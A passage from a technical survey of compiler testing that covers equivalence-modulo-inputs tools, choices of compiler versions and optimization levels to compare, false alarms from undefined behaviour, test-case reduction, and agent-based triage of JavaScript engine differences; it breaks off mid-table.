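Csmith programs were good seeds partly because much of their code never runs. The ones Orion used averaged 4,590 lines, of which 1,327 were unexecuted. They also take no input, so a statement that doesn't run in one execution will never run, and deleting it gives a program equivalent to the original. Regehr concludes that EMI's apparent advantage, that it can delete code other inputs would need, didn't contribute to most of these results. A perfect optimizer would have removed all the unexecuted code, making the EMI variants identical before the later stages of compilation. The variants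 exposed errors because real optimizers often fail to detect dead code.

One GCC bug is better evidence that the errors matter for real software. Orion exposed it by changing a Csmith program, and other people later found that it also made GCC miscompile the movie player mplayer.

### Athena

Orion can only delete code, so each seed has a limited number of EMI variants. For almost all of the few thousand programs in one of GCC's test suites, it was possible to try every variant. Le, Sun and Su therefore built Athena, which also inserts code into parts of the program that never run (*Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation*, 2015).

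Athena collects statements from existing code and stores each with the context it needs, such as an integer variable or a surrounding loop. It then inserts a statement only where this context is available, renaming variables to fit. One seed contained these lines, in a loop where `f` is always 0:

```c
h = f == 0 ? 0 : 1 % f;
if (f < 1) c = 0;
else       c = 1;                   /* never runs */
```

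The first line computes `1 % f`, the remainder of 1 divided by `f`, only when `f` is not 0, to avoid dividing by zero. Athena replaced `c = 1` with `if (h) break;`. The more complicated control flow caused GCC to skip checking whether `1 % f` could fail, and GCC moved the calculation out of the loop. The compiled program then divided by zero and stopped.

Some errors appear only after several changes, so Athena builds each EMI variant from the previous one and uses a score to guide the search. The score is the distance from the seed:

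```text
distance = 0.5 × (1 − shared blocks / all blocks)
         + 0.5 × (1 − shared jumps / all jumps)
         − γ × (difference in size)
```

A block is a stretch of code without branches, and the jumps are the possible moves between blocks. "All" counts everything that appears in either program. The last term discourages very large programs, which take too long to compile, and very small ones, which rarely expose anything. Athena tests every new candidate. If the candidate is farther from the seed than the current EMI variant, the search moves to it. If it is closer, the search moves to it with probability exp(σ × (new distance − old distance)), where σ is a constant, so Athena often accepts small steps back but rarely large ones. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling a huge space that draws more often from high-scoring regions.

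In 19 months, Athena found 72 confirmed errors, 28 of them miscompilations. GCC's developers ranked 17 of the 40 errors in GCC as serious enough to block a release. Le and colleagues then took 15 of the 72 errors and ran both Athena and Orion for a week, starting from the seeds that had originally led to those errors. Athena found 11 of them again, and Orion found two. The test favours Athena, since it had already found all 15, but it shows that deletion alone would probably have missed most of them.

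The work on Athena left the question about real code open. Le and colleagues tried inserting statements from the integer benchmarks into Csmith programs, but this was ineffective because Csmith programs rarely contain the types and variables that real code needs, so they took the statements from the Csmith seeds instead.

### Hermes

Changes to unexecuted code have two other weaknesses. The compiler may recognise the code as dead and delete it, which wastes the change. If the compiler mistranslates the changed code itself, the test doesn't reveal the mistake, because the code never runs. Sun, Le and Su addressed both problems in *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* with Hermes, which inserts code into the parts of a program that do run.

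Hermes first runs the seed and records every value that the variables take at selected points. It can then insert any of the following without changing the output:

- a block of new code behind a condition that the recorded values always make false;
- a condition that is always true, placed around an existing statement;
- a block that does run and changes some variables, but restores them before it ends.

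For the last of these, Hermes has to avoid undefined behaviour in the new code. It builds each expression from small parts, works out every value each part could have, and rejects an operator if any of those values would make it undefined.

One inserted block read element 65,535 of a two-element array inside `if (a < 0)`. Since `a` was always 0, the read should never have run, but GCC assumed that reading a local array could not fail and moved the read ahead of the condition, so the program crashed. In another case, Hermes inserted a block that changed a variable `f`, called `abort` if `c < f`, and then restored `f`. The comparison was false, but a mistake in Clang's analysis ignored `c`, so Clang treated the comparison as always true and the program aborted.

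Hermes found 168 confirmed errors, including 76 miscompilations. Sun and colleagues say testing lasted 13 months, but the dates they give, May 2015 to March 2016, are ten months apart.

| Tool | What it changes | Testing period | Confirmed errors | Miscompilations | Crashes | Slow compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Deletes unexecuted code | 11 months | 147 | 95 | 33 | 19 |
| Athena | Deletes and inserts unexecuted code | 19 months | 72 | 28 | 39 | 5 |
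| Hermes | Inserts code into parts that run | 10 or 13 months | 168 | 76 | 90 | 2 |

These totals don't show which tool is better. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the number of errors found depends as much on how reliable the software already is as on the testing method. Athena's count may be lower partly because it tested compilers after developers had fixed many of the errors Orion had found.

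Direct comparisons are more useful. Sun and colleagues ran Athena and Hermes for the same period, and Athena found only a few errors. They also gave Athena the seeds for 28 errors that Hermes had found, and it found three of those errors. This second comparison has the same bias as Athena's test against Orion.

Sun and colleagues also checked which insertions were needed to expose each of the 28 errors. For 15 of them, more than half, adding blocks behind false conditions was enough. These blocks still never ran, but they were now in the middle of code that the compiler had to keep.

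The wider project later reported 1,141 errors in GCC and LLVM, and developers had fixed 636 of them, according to *EMI Testing* by Su, Afshari and colleagues. The total appears to include some errors found by related work that did not use EMI.

### Mutation methods of 2025 and 2026

Mutation-based testing makes new tests by changing existing programs. Some later methods still preserve the program's output, so they can detect miscompilations. *QEMI* (2026) applies the original definition to the software used to program quantum computers, where not needing a reference implementation is again an advantage.

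*Soliduzz*, the project on blockchain compilers, removes the restriction to inputs chosen in advance. It puts the original calculation and a changed copy in the same program. The original records whether it reached a certain statement. If it did, the copy uses the same statement, and otherwise it contains a changed one:

```text
original:  r = x + 1;  if x < 10 { r = r + 2; reached = yes }
copy:      s = x + 1;  if x < 10 { if reached, s = s + 2; otherwise s = s + 3 }
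check:     r equals s
```

No value of `x` can make the changed statement run, so the check should hold for every input. Existing analysis tools can then search for a value that makes the check fail. Soliduzz found 24 compiler errors, only six of which were miscompilations. In a test on 20 miscompilations, it exposed nine within 72 hours, but only five when its developers turned off this form of EMI.

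Other methods change what the program does. This allows much more variety but leaves no expected output to compare with, so these methods mostly look for crashes. The tool in *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* takes its changes from old bug reports. A language model rewrites a program that once broke a compiler into a similar program that doesn't, and other models write a script that makes the reverse change to any program. This produced 587 kinds of change from 1,760 reports. One pair of changes, which added a missing function declaration and then replaced the keyword `extern` with `static`, crashed Clang because of a fault from 2021. The tool found 65 errors in GCC and LLVM, and developers confirmed or fixed 60 of them.

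Language models can also write the test programs, but this is slow. Fuzz4All, which works this way, produced about 450,000 programs in 14 day-long runs, while the tool based on bug reports produced about 6.7 million in one day. *FunFuzz* (2026), a newer system that uses language models, exposed 14 distinct internal failures in GCC over three day-long runs, compared with five for Fuzz4All and nine for Kitten, a mutation tool.

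*Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) argues that fixed rules for changing programs limit the variety of tests, and instead uses language models to build tests from real-world programs. It still describes EMI tools as among the most effective. GrayC, by contrast, has found crashes but no miscompilations.

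## Which variants should be compared: settings, versions or rival compilers?

A comparison can reveal a fault only if the variants do not all share it. Compiler testers usually compare one compiler at several optimization levels, several versions of one compiler, or compilers written by different teams. *Solsmith* calls these cross-optimization, cross-version and cross-compilation.

| Variants | What they share | Faults that stay invisible |
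|---|---|---|
| Levels of one compiler | The front end, most of the back end, and any pass that runs at every level | Errors that give the same wrong result at every level |
| Versions of one compiler | All the code that did not change between them | Errors older than the oldest version compared |
| Independent compilers | The language standard, and perhaps some borrowed code or ideas | Mistakes that every team made |

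The error in Ubuntu's patched GCC shows how much the choice matters. This is the function involved:

```c
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

C converts both values to `int` before comparing them, so the function should compare 1 with 255 and return 0. Ubuntu's compiler returned 1. (One way to get this answer is to read the eight bits of `y` as a signed number, which turns 255 into −1.)

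| Variants compared | Results | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu's GCC at -O0, -O1, -Os, -O2 and -O3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Agreement |
| Ubuntu's GCC and the standard GCC it came from | 1, 0 | A difference |
| Ubuntu's GCC and any other compiler that gets this right | 1, 0 | A difference |

Two Ubuntu releases with the same faulty patch would have agreed as well. Other vendors' compilers have had similar errors. Sheridan's *Practical Testing of a C99 Compiler Using Output Comparison* describes testing a compiler for Palm's handhelds against other compilers, which exposed several hundred errors. Most were in the company's own code, but one existed only in Apple's version of GCC and another only in Suse's.

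Le and colleagues used Orion, the tool that deletes unexecuted code, to find errors in the latest development versions of GCC and LLVM, then checked whether each error also affected older releases. Of the 79 confirmed GCC errors, 34 also affected GCC 4.8, 21 affected 4.7 and only one affected 4.4. In LLVM, 44 of 68 affected version 3.3 and four affected 2.9. Comparing the development version with GCC 4.8 could therefore have missed up to 34 errors, while comparing it with 4.4 would have missed at most one. But an old version has errors of its own, which developers may have fixed long ago, and may not accept newer programs. Solsmith, for example, supports only Solidity 0.8.0 and later, partly because the syntax changed between versions.

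Independent compilers have the least in common. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers print the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most errors are in passes that work on the intermediate representation, which differs a lot between compilers. However, a new language may have only one compiler.

Comparing rival compilers can also reveal code that is correct but slow. Testers expect code compiled at -O3 to run faster than code compiled at -O0, so a difference in speed between levels is not a sign of a fault. A difference between two compilers that are both meant to produce fast code is more informative. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Unseen Delta*, found speed gaps of 5% to 80.8% between programs compiled by recent versions of GCC and Clang.

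### The unoptimized build as a reference

Testers who compare levels often use -O0 as the reference, because very little of the optimizer runs. This is usually a good choice. In *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild*, Regehr says that most compiler errors don't affect unoptimized programs. But Csmith exposed 23 errors that do:

| Compiler | Crashes at -O0 | Wrong code at -O0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
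| GCC | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LLVM | 10 | 9 | 19 |

These make up about 5% of the errors that Yang and colleagues reported in GCC and 9% in LLVM. The researchers call them "pernicious" because programmers commonly believe that turning off the optimizer avoids compiler errors.

A crash is obvious without a reference, so the 11 wrong-code errors matter most here. If the -O0 build is wrong and the -O2 build is right, the outputs still differ, so the tester will find the fault but may blame the optimizer at first.

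Regehr suggests a pair that shares much less, such as Clang at -O0 and GCC at -O2. He meant it for a tool that proves two compiled programs equivalent, but the same pair would work for comparing outputs. An error would go undetected only if both compilers made it, and he notes that few programs are miscompiled by more than one compiler.

### Which levels to test

Le and colleagues recorded which optimization levels each of Orion's confirmed errors affected. Many errors affected more than one level, so the rows add up to more than the totals.

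| Compiler | All confirmed errors | -O1 | -Os | -O2 | -O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 79 | 21 | 33 | 41 | 70 |
| LLVM | 68 | 15 | 29 | 36 | 62 |

If a tester has time for only one optimized level, -O3 looks like the best choice from these figures. It would have exposed 132 of the 147 errors, compared with 77 at -O2 and 36 at -O1. But it would have missed nine errors in GCC and six in LLVM, or about 10% of the total. Errors that affected only one level were usually at -Os. This makes sense, because -Os is the only one of these levels that aims for small code, and fewer people use it.

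Testing at -O3 can miss bugs that other levels expose, even though -O3 turns on almost every optimization. *Configuring Test Generators using Bug Reports* (2020) compared only -O0 with -O3 to save time, but acknowledges that optimizations compete. When the compiler can apply either of two optimizations, it may choose one at -O3 and the other at -O2. An extra pass can also rewrite or remove the code that a faulty pass would have mishandled.

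Testing both 32-bit and 64-bit code mattered more than testing every optimization level instead of only -O3. Of Orion's 147 errors, 25 affected only 32-bit code and 39 affected only 64-bit code. Testing only 64-bit code at every level would have missed 25 errors, while testing both kinds of code at only -O3 would have missed 15. Some programs correctly print different results in 32-bit and 64-bit modes, so each mode needs its own reference output.

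These choices multiply quickly. Sheridan's compiler had five optimization levels and three options for debugging information, which makes 15 combinations. When time was short, the most useful choice was full optimization with debugging information. Sheridan thought a better compromise was to test the six combinations of the lowest and highest optimization levels with all three debugging options.

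### A controlled comparison

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques*, tested GCC 4.4.3 and LLVM 2.6 with three methods, running each for 90 hours on the same sequence of Csmith programs. The methods compared optimization levels, rival compilers, and programs with their EMI variants. None compared versions of the same compiler.

To compare optimization levels, they checked the output at -O1, -Os, -O2 and -O3 against the output at -O0. To compare rival compilers, they compiled each program with GCC and LLVM at the same level. If the outputs differed, they used Intel's compiler, with its optimizer off, to decide which was wrong. For EMI, they wrote their own version of Orion and made eight variants of each program.

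They needed to count errors rather than failing programs, because the two counts can differ greatly. Of five GCC errors that they checked by hand, one made 877 programs fail, while three made one program fail each. For every failing program, they searched the compiler's later history for the change that fixed it, then counted the distinct changes. This method undercounts errors if developers fixed two in the same change.

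| | Levels | Rival compilers | EMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in GCC | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Errors in LLVM | 13 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 26 | 16 |
| Errors that only this method found | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Compilations per original program | 5 | 11 | 45 |
| Original programs tested on GCC | 62,552 | 27,990 | 4,794 |
| Original programs tested on LLVM | 64,385 | 27,990 | 5,040 |

The three methods found 41 different errors between them. Comparing optimization levels found the most, mainly because it got through programs faster. When Chen and colleagues gave all three methods the same programs, including the EMI variants, comparing rival compilers found 34 errors, comparing levels found 28, and EMI found 16. This suggests that a rival compiler is the stronger test of any one program. Comparing levels may also have had more machine time. Comparing GCC with LLVM tests both at once, and the identical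 program counts suggest that a single 90-hour run covered both compilers.

In GCC, comparing optimization levels found every error that comparing rival compilers found, and six more. In LLVM, however, comparing rivals found five errors that, much like the Ubuntu error, did not show up as a difference between levels. Comparing rivals also found its first LLVM error after 34 seconds, while comparing levels took more than three hours.

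This is close to the experiment Regehr had proposed, and EMI came last. But plain Csmith programs could still expose bugs in LLVM 2.6, which miscompiled about 0.25% of them in the million-program experiment by Yang and colleagues. The result is therefore weak evidence of how EMI would perform on a compiler that Csmith has already tested heavily. Chen and colleagues recommend using all three methods, starting with comparing optimization levels, then rival compilers, then EMI.

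### Individual flags

An optimization level is a preset for many separate flags, each of which turns an optimization on or off. McKeeman described flags as inputs that testers forget. GCC has around 200 that affect optimization, so if each is either on or off, the number of possible settings is

2^200 ≈ 1.6 × 10^60.

Even if compiling and running a program took a millisecond, trying one program with every combination of flags would take about 5 × 10^49 years. Each additional flag doubles the time, so even 40 flags would take about 35 years per program.

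Testing every pair of flags is much easier. There are 19,900 pairs of 200 flags, and each pair has four possible states (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 79,600 cases. A random setting has a one in four chance of including any given case. The expected number of cases missing from 50 random settings is therefore

79,600 × (3/4)^50 ≈ 0.045,

so 50 settings have a better than 95% chance of covering them all. An error that needs 20 flags in a particular state is another matter, because only about one random setting in a million will have it. The test program must also contain code that triggers the error.

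According to GCC's *3.12 Options That Control Optimization*, most optimizations stay off at -O0 even if the user asks for them by name, so adding a flag to -O0 may test nothing. A tester has to start from a higher level and change flags from there, though some optimizations have no flag.

Orion used only the standard levels. *Boosting Compiler Testing via Compiler Optimization Exploration* (2022) reports that 83.54% of the errors in its experiments on flag settings appeared only under other settings, and that every error that appeared at the standard levels also appeared under some other setting. The percentage would depend on which settings the researchers tried, and an error that needs an unusual setting probably affects fewer users than one at -O2. The researchers also found that turning on a flag can expose an error or hide it, so turning on as many as possible is not the best strategy.

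The COTest tool uses machine learning to predict how likely a program is to expose an error under a given compiler setting. It generates a varied set of candidate settings for each program and runs only those with the highest predicted likelihood. It found 17 new errors, and developers confirmed or fixed 11 of them.

Other papers choose settings differently. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) adds random combinations of flags to the five usual optimization levels. *CombCT Compiler Testing via Combinatorial Testing* (2026) applies combinatorial testing to sequences of optimizations. This generally means covering every small group of choices, such as every pair, in as few tests as possible. It found 14 new errors in GCC and LLVM, and developers confirmed or fixed 13 of them.

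Flags normally apply to a whole program, but C and C++ also have attributes, which are instructions to the compiler about a single function or variable. For example, `always_inline` makes the compiler inline one function, much as the keyword `inline` did in Orion's Clang example. *Unveiling Compiler Faults via Attribute-Guided Compilation Space Exploration* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Atlas, a tool that inserts attributes into test programs so that the compiler treats parts of a program differently. Atlas found 73 errors in GCC and LLVM, and developers confirmed or fixed 58.

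Some parts of a compiler run only when the user gives a particular flag. *GapForge* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to reach such code. The model compares compiler lines that no test has run with nearby lines that tests have run, then works out what kind of program, and which flags, would reach the missing lines. In 72 hours, the resulting programs covered 68% of GCC's core code and 69% of LLVM's, compared with 51% and 59% for Csmith. Without the advice on flags and some related advice on program structure, GapForge covered 19,480 fewer lines of GCC in a 24-hour test, a drop of about 4%.

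Zhu and colleagues looked for miscompilations by comparing the programs' outputs at -O0, -O1, -O2 and -O3. With a day's worth of programs, GapForge found eight crashes and four miscompilations, while Csmith found no failures. But the comparison left out -Os, so it would miss errors confined to that level. It would also miss front-end mistakes that affect all four levels alike, although some of the code GapForge reaches is in the front end.

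Flags can also help a tester find the cause of a failure. *Where Did My Variable Go?* (2022), which looks for gaps in the information that compilers produce for debuggers, recompiles a failing program at the same optimization level, turning off one flag at a time. If the problem disappears, the optimization that flag controls is the suspected cause. This takes only 81 to 151 compilations in GCC, depending on the level, because it never combines flags. It can miss the cause if the responsible optimization has no flag. In Clang, a tester can instead stop the optimizer after a chosen number of steps and search for the step that first makes the problem appear.

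## Why does undefined behaviour cause false alarms, and how are they removed?

The comparisons in the last section assume that each test program has only one correct output. When the language allows more than one, correct compilers can disagree, and a tester who reports the disagreement raises a false alarm. Compiler developers already get many false alarms from other people. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) quotes Keil, which makes a C compiler, as saying that fewer than 1% of the bug reports it receives are about actual bugs.

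### What the C standard leaves open

Csmith has to deal with three categories of behaviour that the 1999 C standard leaves open. There are 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, where any result is allowed; 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler picks from several options; and 114 kinds of implementation-defined behaviour, where the compiler must also document its choice and keep to it.

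Implementation-defined behaviour causes the least trouble, because testers can limit the comparison to compilers that make the same choices, but it can still produce unexpected differences. Li and Su (2023), in *Finding Unstable Code via Compiler-Driven Differential Testing*, built the PHP interpreter with several compilers, and some of the copies reported an error on line 2 of a script when it was on line 3. This happened because compilers may interpret `__LINE__`, the C macro for the current line number, in more than one way.

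Undefined behaviour causes the most trouble. Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026), in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, quote the C standard's examples of what may happen, which range from ignoring the situation "with unpredictable results" to stopping the program. A later version, C17, lists 211 circumstances that lead to undefined behaviour.

### Two builds that differ when neither compiler is wrong

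This function asks whether a number plus one is greater than the number:

```c
int bigger(int x) { return (x + 1) > x; }
```

Suppose the program calls it with `INT_MAX`, the largest value an `int` can hold. One build does the addition, and on most machines the result wraps round to `INT_MIN`, the smallest value. `INT_MIN` is not greater than `INT_MAX`, so the function returns 0. In another build, the optimizer replaces the whole expression with 1, because x + 1 is always greater than x in ordinary arithmetic.

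The outputs differ, but both compilers are right. The fault is in the program, because its addition overflows and the standard then allows any result. A single compiler may even follow both rules in different places, as Yang and colleagues found with three compilers.

Compilers make such simplifications because they are allowed to assume that a valid program never does anything undefined. This lets them produce faster code, although Ruohonen and Sierszecki cite results suggesting that the gains are small. It can also create serious security flaws. Yang and colleagues describe how the developers of Native Client, Google's software for running untrusted code safely, reorganised some code and introduced `1 << 32` on a machine with 32-bit integers. Shifting a number by its full width is undefined, and the compiler turned a security check into an instruction that does nothing.

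### Why a few bad test programs matter

Miscompilations are rare, so even a small number of faulty test programs can produce most of the alarms. Let *b* be the number of programs per million that the compiler miscompiles, and *u* the number per million with undetected undefined behaviour that changes the output. If the two groups don't overlap, the share of alarms that are real is

*b* / (*b* + *u*).

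In the million-program experiment by Yang and colleagues, GCC 4.5.0 miscompiled 54 programs per million and LLVM 2.8 miscompiled two. The values of *u* in this table are invented for illustration.

| Compiler | *b* | *u* | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 4.5.0 | 54 | 500 | 10% |
| GCC 4.5.0 | 54 | 5 | 92% |
| LLVM 2.8 | 2 | 5 | 29% |

In the first row, 99.95% of the test programs are fine, yet only about one alarm in ten is real. The last two rows use equally clean programs, but most alarms are false for the better compiler. As a compiler improves, its tests must therefore contain a smaller share of bad programs. To keep 90% of alarms real, a tester could tolerate six bad programs per million for GCC 4.5.0, but only about one per 4.5 million for LLVM 2.8.

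Undefined behaviour is common in real software. Ruohonen and Sierszecki rebuilt a Linux desktop with a tool that detects some of it, then carried out 59 everyday tasks, such as opening a calculator and watching a video. They got warnings about nearly 11,000 different places in the source code, more than 500 of them from logging in. Some of the warnings may be mistaken, and many of the flagged operations probably never change what a program prints. But the result helps explain why Le and colleagues struggled to get reportable errors out of real programs, and why most testers generate their own programs.

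### Four ways to remove false alarms

The most thorough approach is to generate only valid programs, as Csmith does. This works only for generated programs, and it restricts what they can contain. The generator's developers also have to know every hazard, and the C standard is not always clear. For example, it does not explicitly say that `INT_MIN % -1` is undefined, but Yang and colleagues found that most compilers treat it that way.

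McKeeman instead let his generator produce invalid programs and checked them afterwards. Whenever the outputs differed, his system generated the same program again with every arithmetic operator replaced by a call to a checking function. On a machine with 32-bit integers, the one for shifting a number to the left works like this:

```c
int checked_shift(int number, int places) {
    if (places < 0 || places > 31)
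        abort();                 /* the shift is not allowed */
    return number << places;
}
```

If any check failed, the system discarded the test. This takes little extra computation, because only the few programs that produce a difference need a second run, and the original program keeps its ordinary operators. But checks on arithmetic can't detect a bad pointer or an uninitialized variable. They also become outdated when the language standard changes. McKeeman worked from the 1990 standard, so the function above would accept `1 << 31`, which the 1999 standard makes undefined because it shifts a 1 into the sign bit.

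Sanitizers automate the same idea and cover much more. A sanitizer is a compiler feature that adds checks to a program to report certain kinds of undefined behaviour as it runs. AddressSanitizer (ASan) checks for memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan), the tool used in the desktop experiment, checks for various errors, including integer overflow and division by zero. MemorySanitizer (MSan) checks for uses of uninitialized memory.

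Even when used together, sanitizers miss some undefined behaviour. C does not define whether one pointer is less than another if they point to different objects, and according to Li and Su nobody knows how to write a suitable check for this. MSan reports an uninitialized value only if the program uses it to decide which code to run next, because reporting every use would also cause false alarms. A program that only prints an uninitialized variable therefore passes, even though this is one of the easiest ways to make two builds print different things. Sanitizers can also have bugs.

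The strictest checkers are interpreters, which run a program directly instead of compiling it. One of them, KCC, follows a formal definition of C, a set of mathematical rules for what each step of a program does. If no rule applies to the next step, KCC stops and reports an error. Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, can work in much the same way on programs that take no input, such as those Csmith generates.

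KCC and Frama-C both detect many problems that sanitizers and compiler warnings miss, but they are slow. Regehr and colleagues compared the two tools' verdicts, another use of differential testing, and found a few bugs in the tools. Other disagreements arose because the tools have different aims. Frama-C accepts some common extensions to C that KCC rejects because they are not in the standard. The remaining disagreements arose where the standard is unclear, such as on whether an expression may assign to two small fields of a struct if they share a byte. Regehr and colleagues could not always settle these cases, even after asking experts.

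### Shrinking a failing program

A valid test program can become invalid after it has exposed an error. Testers shorten it with a reducer, a tool that works much like McKeeman's shrinking step and keeps each change if the compilers still disagree. Regehr and colleagues show what can go wrong:

```c
int main(void) {
    int x;
    x = 2;             /* the reducer deletes this line */
    return x + 1;
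}
```

Suppose one compiler correctly returns 3 and another returns something else because of a bug. Without the marked line, the program reads `x` before giving it a value, so even two correct compilers can return different results. GCC and Clang return different results on a common Linux system with their optimizers off. Removing the line shortens the program and the outputs still differ, so a simple reducer keeps the change. All later changes then start from an invalid program, and the final program usually no longer triggers the original bug.

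This happens often because a reducer tries thousands of deletions and keeps those that preserve a difference. Much of the code it can delete prevents undefined behaviour, for example by initializing a variable or keeping an index within an array. Regehr considers a reduction that ignores the problem "roughly 100% likely" to end with undefined behaviour instead of a compiler bug.

C-Reduce, the best of three reducers that Regehr and colleagues built, tests for validity after every change:

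1. Make one change. C-Reduce has more than 50 kinds, from deleting a few lines to removing a function's parameter along with the matching value in every call.
2. Compile the program, and reject the change if this fails or produces a warning that reliably indicates invalid code.
3. Check that the compilers still disagree.
4. Run KCC or Frama-C, and reject the change if it reports undefined behaviour.
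5. Keep the change if the program has passed every step, and otherwise undo it and try another.

The slowest check comes last, so it runs only on programs that have passed the others. C-Reduce stops when none of its changes makes any more progress.

Regehr and colleagues tried this on 41 Csmith programs that exposed miscompilations and averaged about 58,000 bytes. With Frama-C as the checker, C-Reduce cut them to an average of 258 bytes, compared with 7,256 for Berkeley delta, a line-deleting reducer that compiler developers commonly used. Half of the reductions took seven minutes or less. With KCC as the checker, the median was 72 minutes.

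They then repeated the reductions without KCC or Frama-C, relying on compiler warnings, Clang's static analyser and the memory checker Valgrind. Twelve of the 41 reduced programs (29%) had undefined behaviour. This is far lower than the "roughly 100%" Regehr gives for no checking at all, but Regehr and colleagues would still expect developers to start ignoring the tester's reports at that rate.

Another of their reducers cannot produce an invalid program, because it changes some of Csmith's random choices and has Csmith generate the program again with all its usual safety analysis. But changing an early choice tends to alter everything after it, so the code that exposed the error often disappears. The reduced programs averaged more than 14,000 bytes.

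Compiler crashes are easier to handle, because developers will usually fix them even if the program that caused the crash is invalid. C-Reduce therefore skips the slow checks when reducing a program that causes a crash, and it finished each of 57 such reductions in under 20 minutes.

Larger programs are harder to reduce. In *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, Regehr reduced a failing test from GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, which an old version of Clang had miscompiled. The test needed 128 source files. He used another strict interpreter, tis-interpreter, to confirm that the original test was valid and then to check each change. C-Reduce cut the code to just under 4 KB. Without the validity check, it reached 1 KB, but the shorter program wrote past the end of an array, which made it useless as a bug report. Regehr also tried UBSan and ASan instead, but they repeatedly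 failed to detect problems that the reductions introduced, including uninitialized variables. However, tis-interpreter can't handle C++ or assembly code.

### Sorting differences with AI agents

When a tester cannot keep every source of false alarms out of the tests, someone has to sort the differences afterwards. In *SmartOracle*, Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim (2026) used AI agents to do this for JavaScript engines, the programs that run the code in web pages. The JavaScript specification also leaves many details open. For example, when a script converts a certain kind of function to text, Safari's engine includes the function's name, while those in Chrome and Firefox omit it. The specification allows both. A 48-hour run on four engines produced about 10,000 differences, and the researchers say a novice may need more than 30 minutes to review one group of similar ones.

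SmartOracle splits the work among several language-model agents. One isolates the code that causes the difference, another looks up the relevant part of the specification, and a third looks for reasons the difference might be harmless. The agents can run code in any of the engines to check their reasoning. A coordinating agent then decides whether to report the difference.

SmartOracle's recall, the share of real errors it reported, was 0.84 on 44 errors from one earlier study, 0.75 on 16 from another and 0.73 on 238 that the lead researcher had labelled. The first set may have been easier, because its test files contained explicit checks whose failures gave the agents more evidence. SmartOracle wrongly reported 24 of 136 harmless differences as errors, a false-positive rate of 18%.

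Precision, the share of reported differences that are real errors, depends on how common real errors are. They were very common in the labelled set because the researchers started with test files known to expose errors. The recall and false-positive rate for that set imply a precision of about 88%. The table applies the same two rates to sets of 1,000 differences with different shares of real errors.

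| Real errors among the differences | Differences reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 64% (the labelled set) | 529 | 88% |
| 10% | 232 | 31% |
| 1% | 182 | 4% |

Srinivasan and colleagues say that harmless differences can outnumber real errors by more than 100 to 1 in practice, so the last row is probably closest to normal use. In that case, SmartOracle would save a person from reading about four fifths of the differences, but it would discard about a quarter of the real errors, and nearly all the remaining differences would still be false alarms.

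The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and now outdated model, so a current model might do considerably better. Even then, a precision of 50% in the last row would require a false-positive rate below 1%. On the first set of errors, the agents had a recall of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for a single larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through the same steps in order. The agents cost about a tenth as much. They also found eight new problems in current engines. Developers had confirmed four of these, fixing one and giving the other three low priority.

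### Using compilers to test the program

The same disagreements are useful to someone who trusts the compilers and doubts the program. Li and Su give this example, in which a function should refuse to print anything outside a block of memory:

```c
if (offset + len > size || offset < 0 || len < 0) return -1;
if (offset + len < offset) return -1;    /* meant to catch overflow */
dump(data + offset, len);
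```

If `offset` is `INT_MAX - 100` and `len` is 101, the sum overflows. Without optimization, Clang keeps the second test, which detects the overflow, and the function returns −1. At -O2, Clang removes that test, because the sum of two non-negative numbers can be smaller than one of them only if it overflows. The function then prints memory it should have protected.

Li and Su call code like this unstable. Their tool, CompDiff, builds a program with GCC and Clang at five optimization levels each, runs all ten builds on the same input and reports any difference in output. An earlier tool, STACK, by Wang and colleagues, analyses the source without running it and looks for code that an optimizer might unexpectedly discard.

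Li and Su compared CompDiff with sanitizers on 18,142 small programs with known faults from a public collection. This table shows the percentage of faults detected for some categories.

| Fault | ASan, UBSan and MSan together | CompDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 94% | 63% |
| Integer errors | 33% | 11% |
| Division by zero | 54% | 29% |
| Uninitialized memory | 7% | 92% |
| Subtracting unrelated pointers to get a size | 0% | 100% |

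CompDiff found 1,409 faults that the sanitizers missed, and it reported nothing on the corrected versions of the programs. It did badly on integer errors because it can detect a fault only if the builds handle it differently and the effect reaches the output. If every build wraps an overflow the same way, the outputs match and CompDiff misses the error.

The choice of builds mattered here as much as it does for finding compiler errors. The best pair was GCC at -O0 with Clang at -O3, which found about 98% as many faults as all ten builds together. The worst pair was GCC at -O2 with GCC at -O3.

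Li and Su then combined CompDiff with AFL++, a tool that generates inputs by making random changes to existing ones, and ran it on 23 open-source projects. They reported 78 new faults, of which developers had fixed 52. Sanitizers missed 36 of the 78. One was in tcpdump, which displays network traffic. It called a function twice within one statement to format two addresses, but both calls stored their result in the same place, so the second result overwrote the first. Clang and GCC made the calls in opposite orders, so each build printed one address twice, but not the same address. Both outputs were wrong, and a tester could tell only because they differed. The developers fixed the fault and found seven more places that might have the same problem.

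Li and Su attributed 51 of the 78 faults to undefined behaviour and only three to miscompilations, two in GCC and one in Clang.

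## What does comparing compilers catch, and what does it miss?

Comparing compilers misses a bug when faulty compilers agree, because the tester sees no difference to investigate. This is a worse problem than the time wasted when correct compilers disagree. The errors that comparison has caught at least show where it works well.

### Where the errors are

Yang and colleagues classified the errors that Csmith found according to which part of the compiler developers changed to fix them. They left an error unclassified if nobody had fixed it yet or the developer did not say which files had changed.

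| Compiler | Front end | Middle end | Back end | Unclassified | Total |
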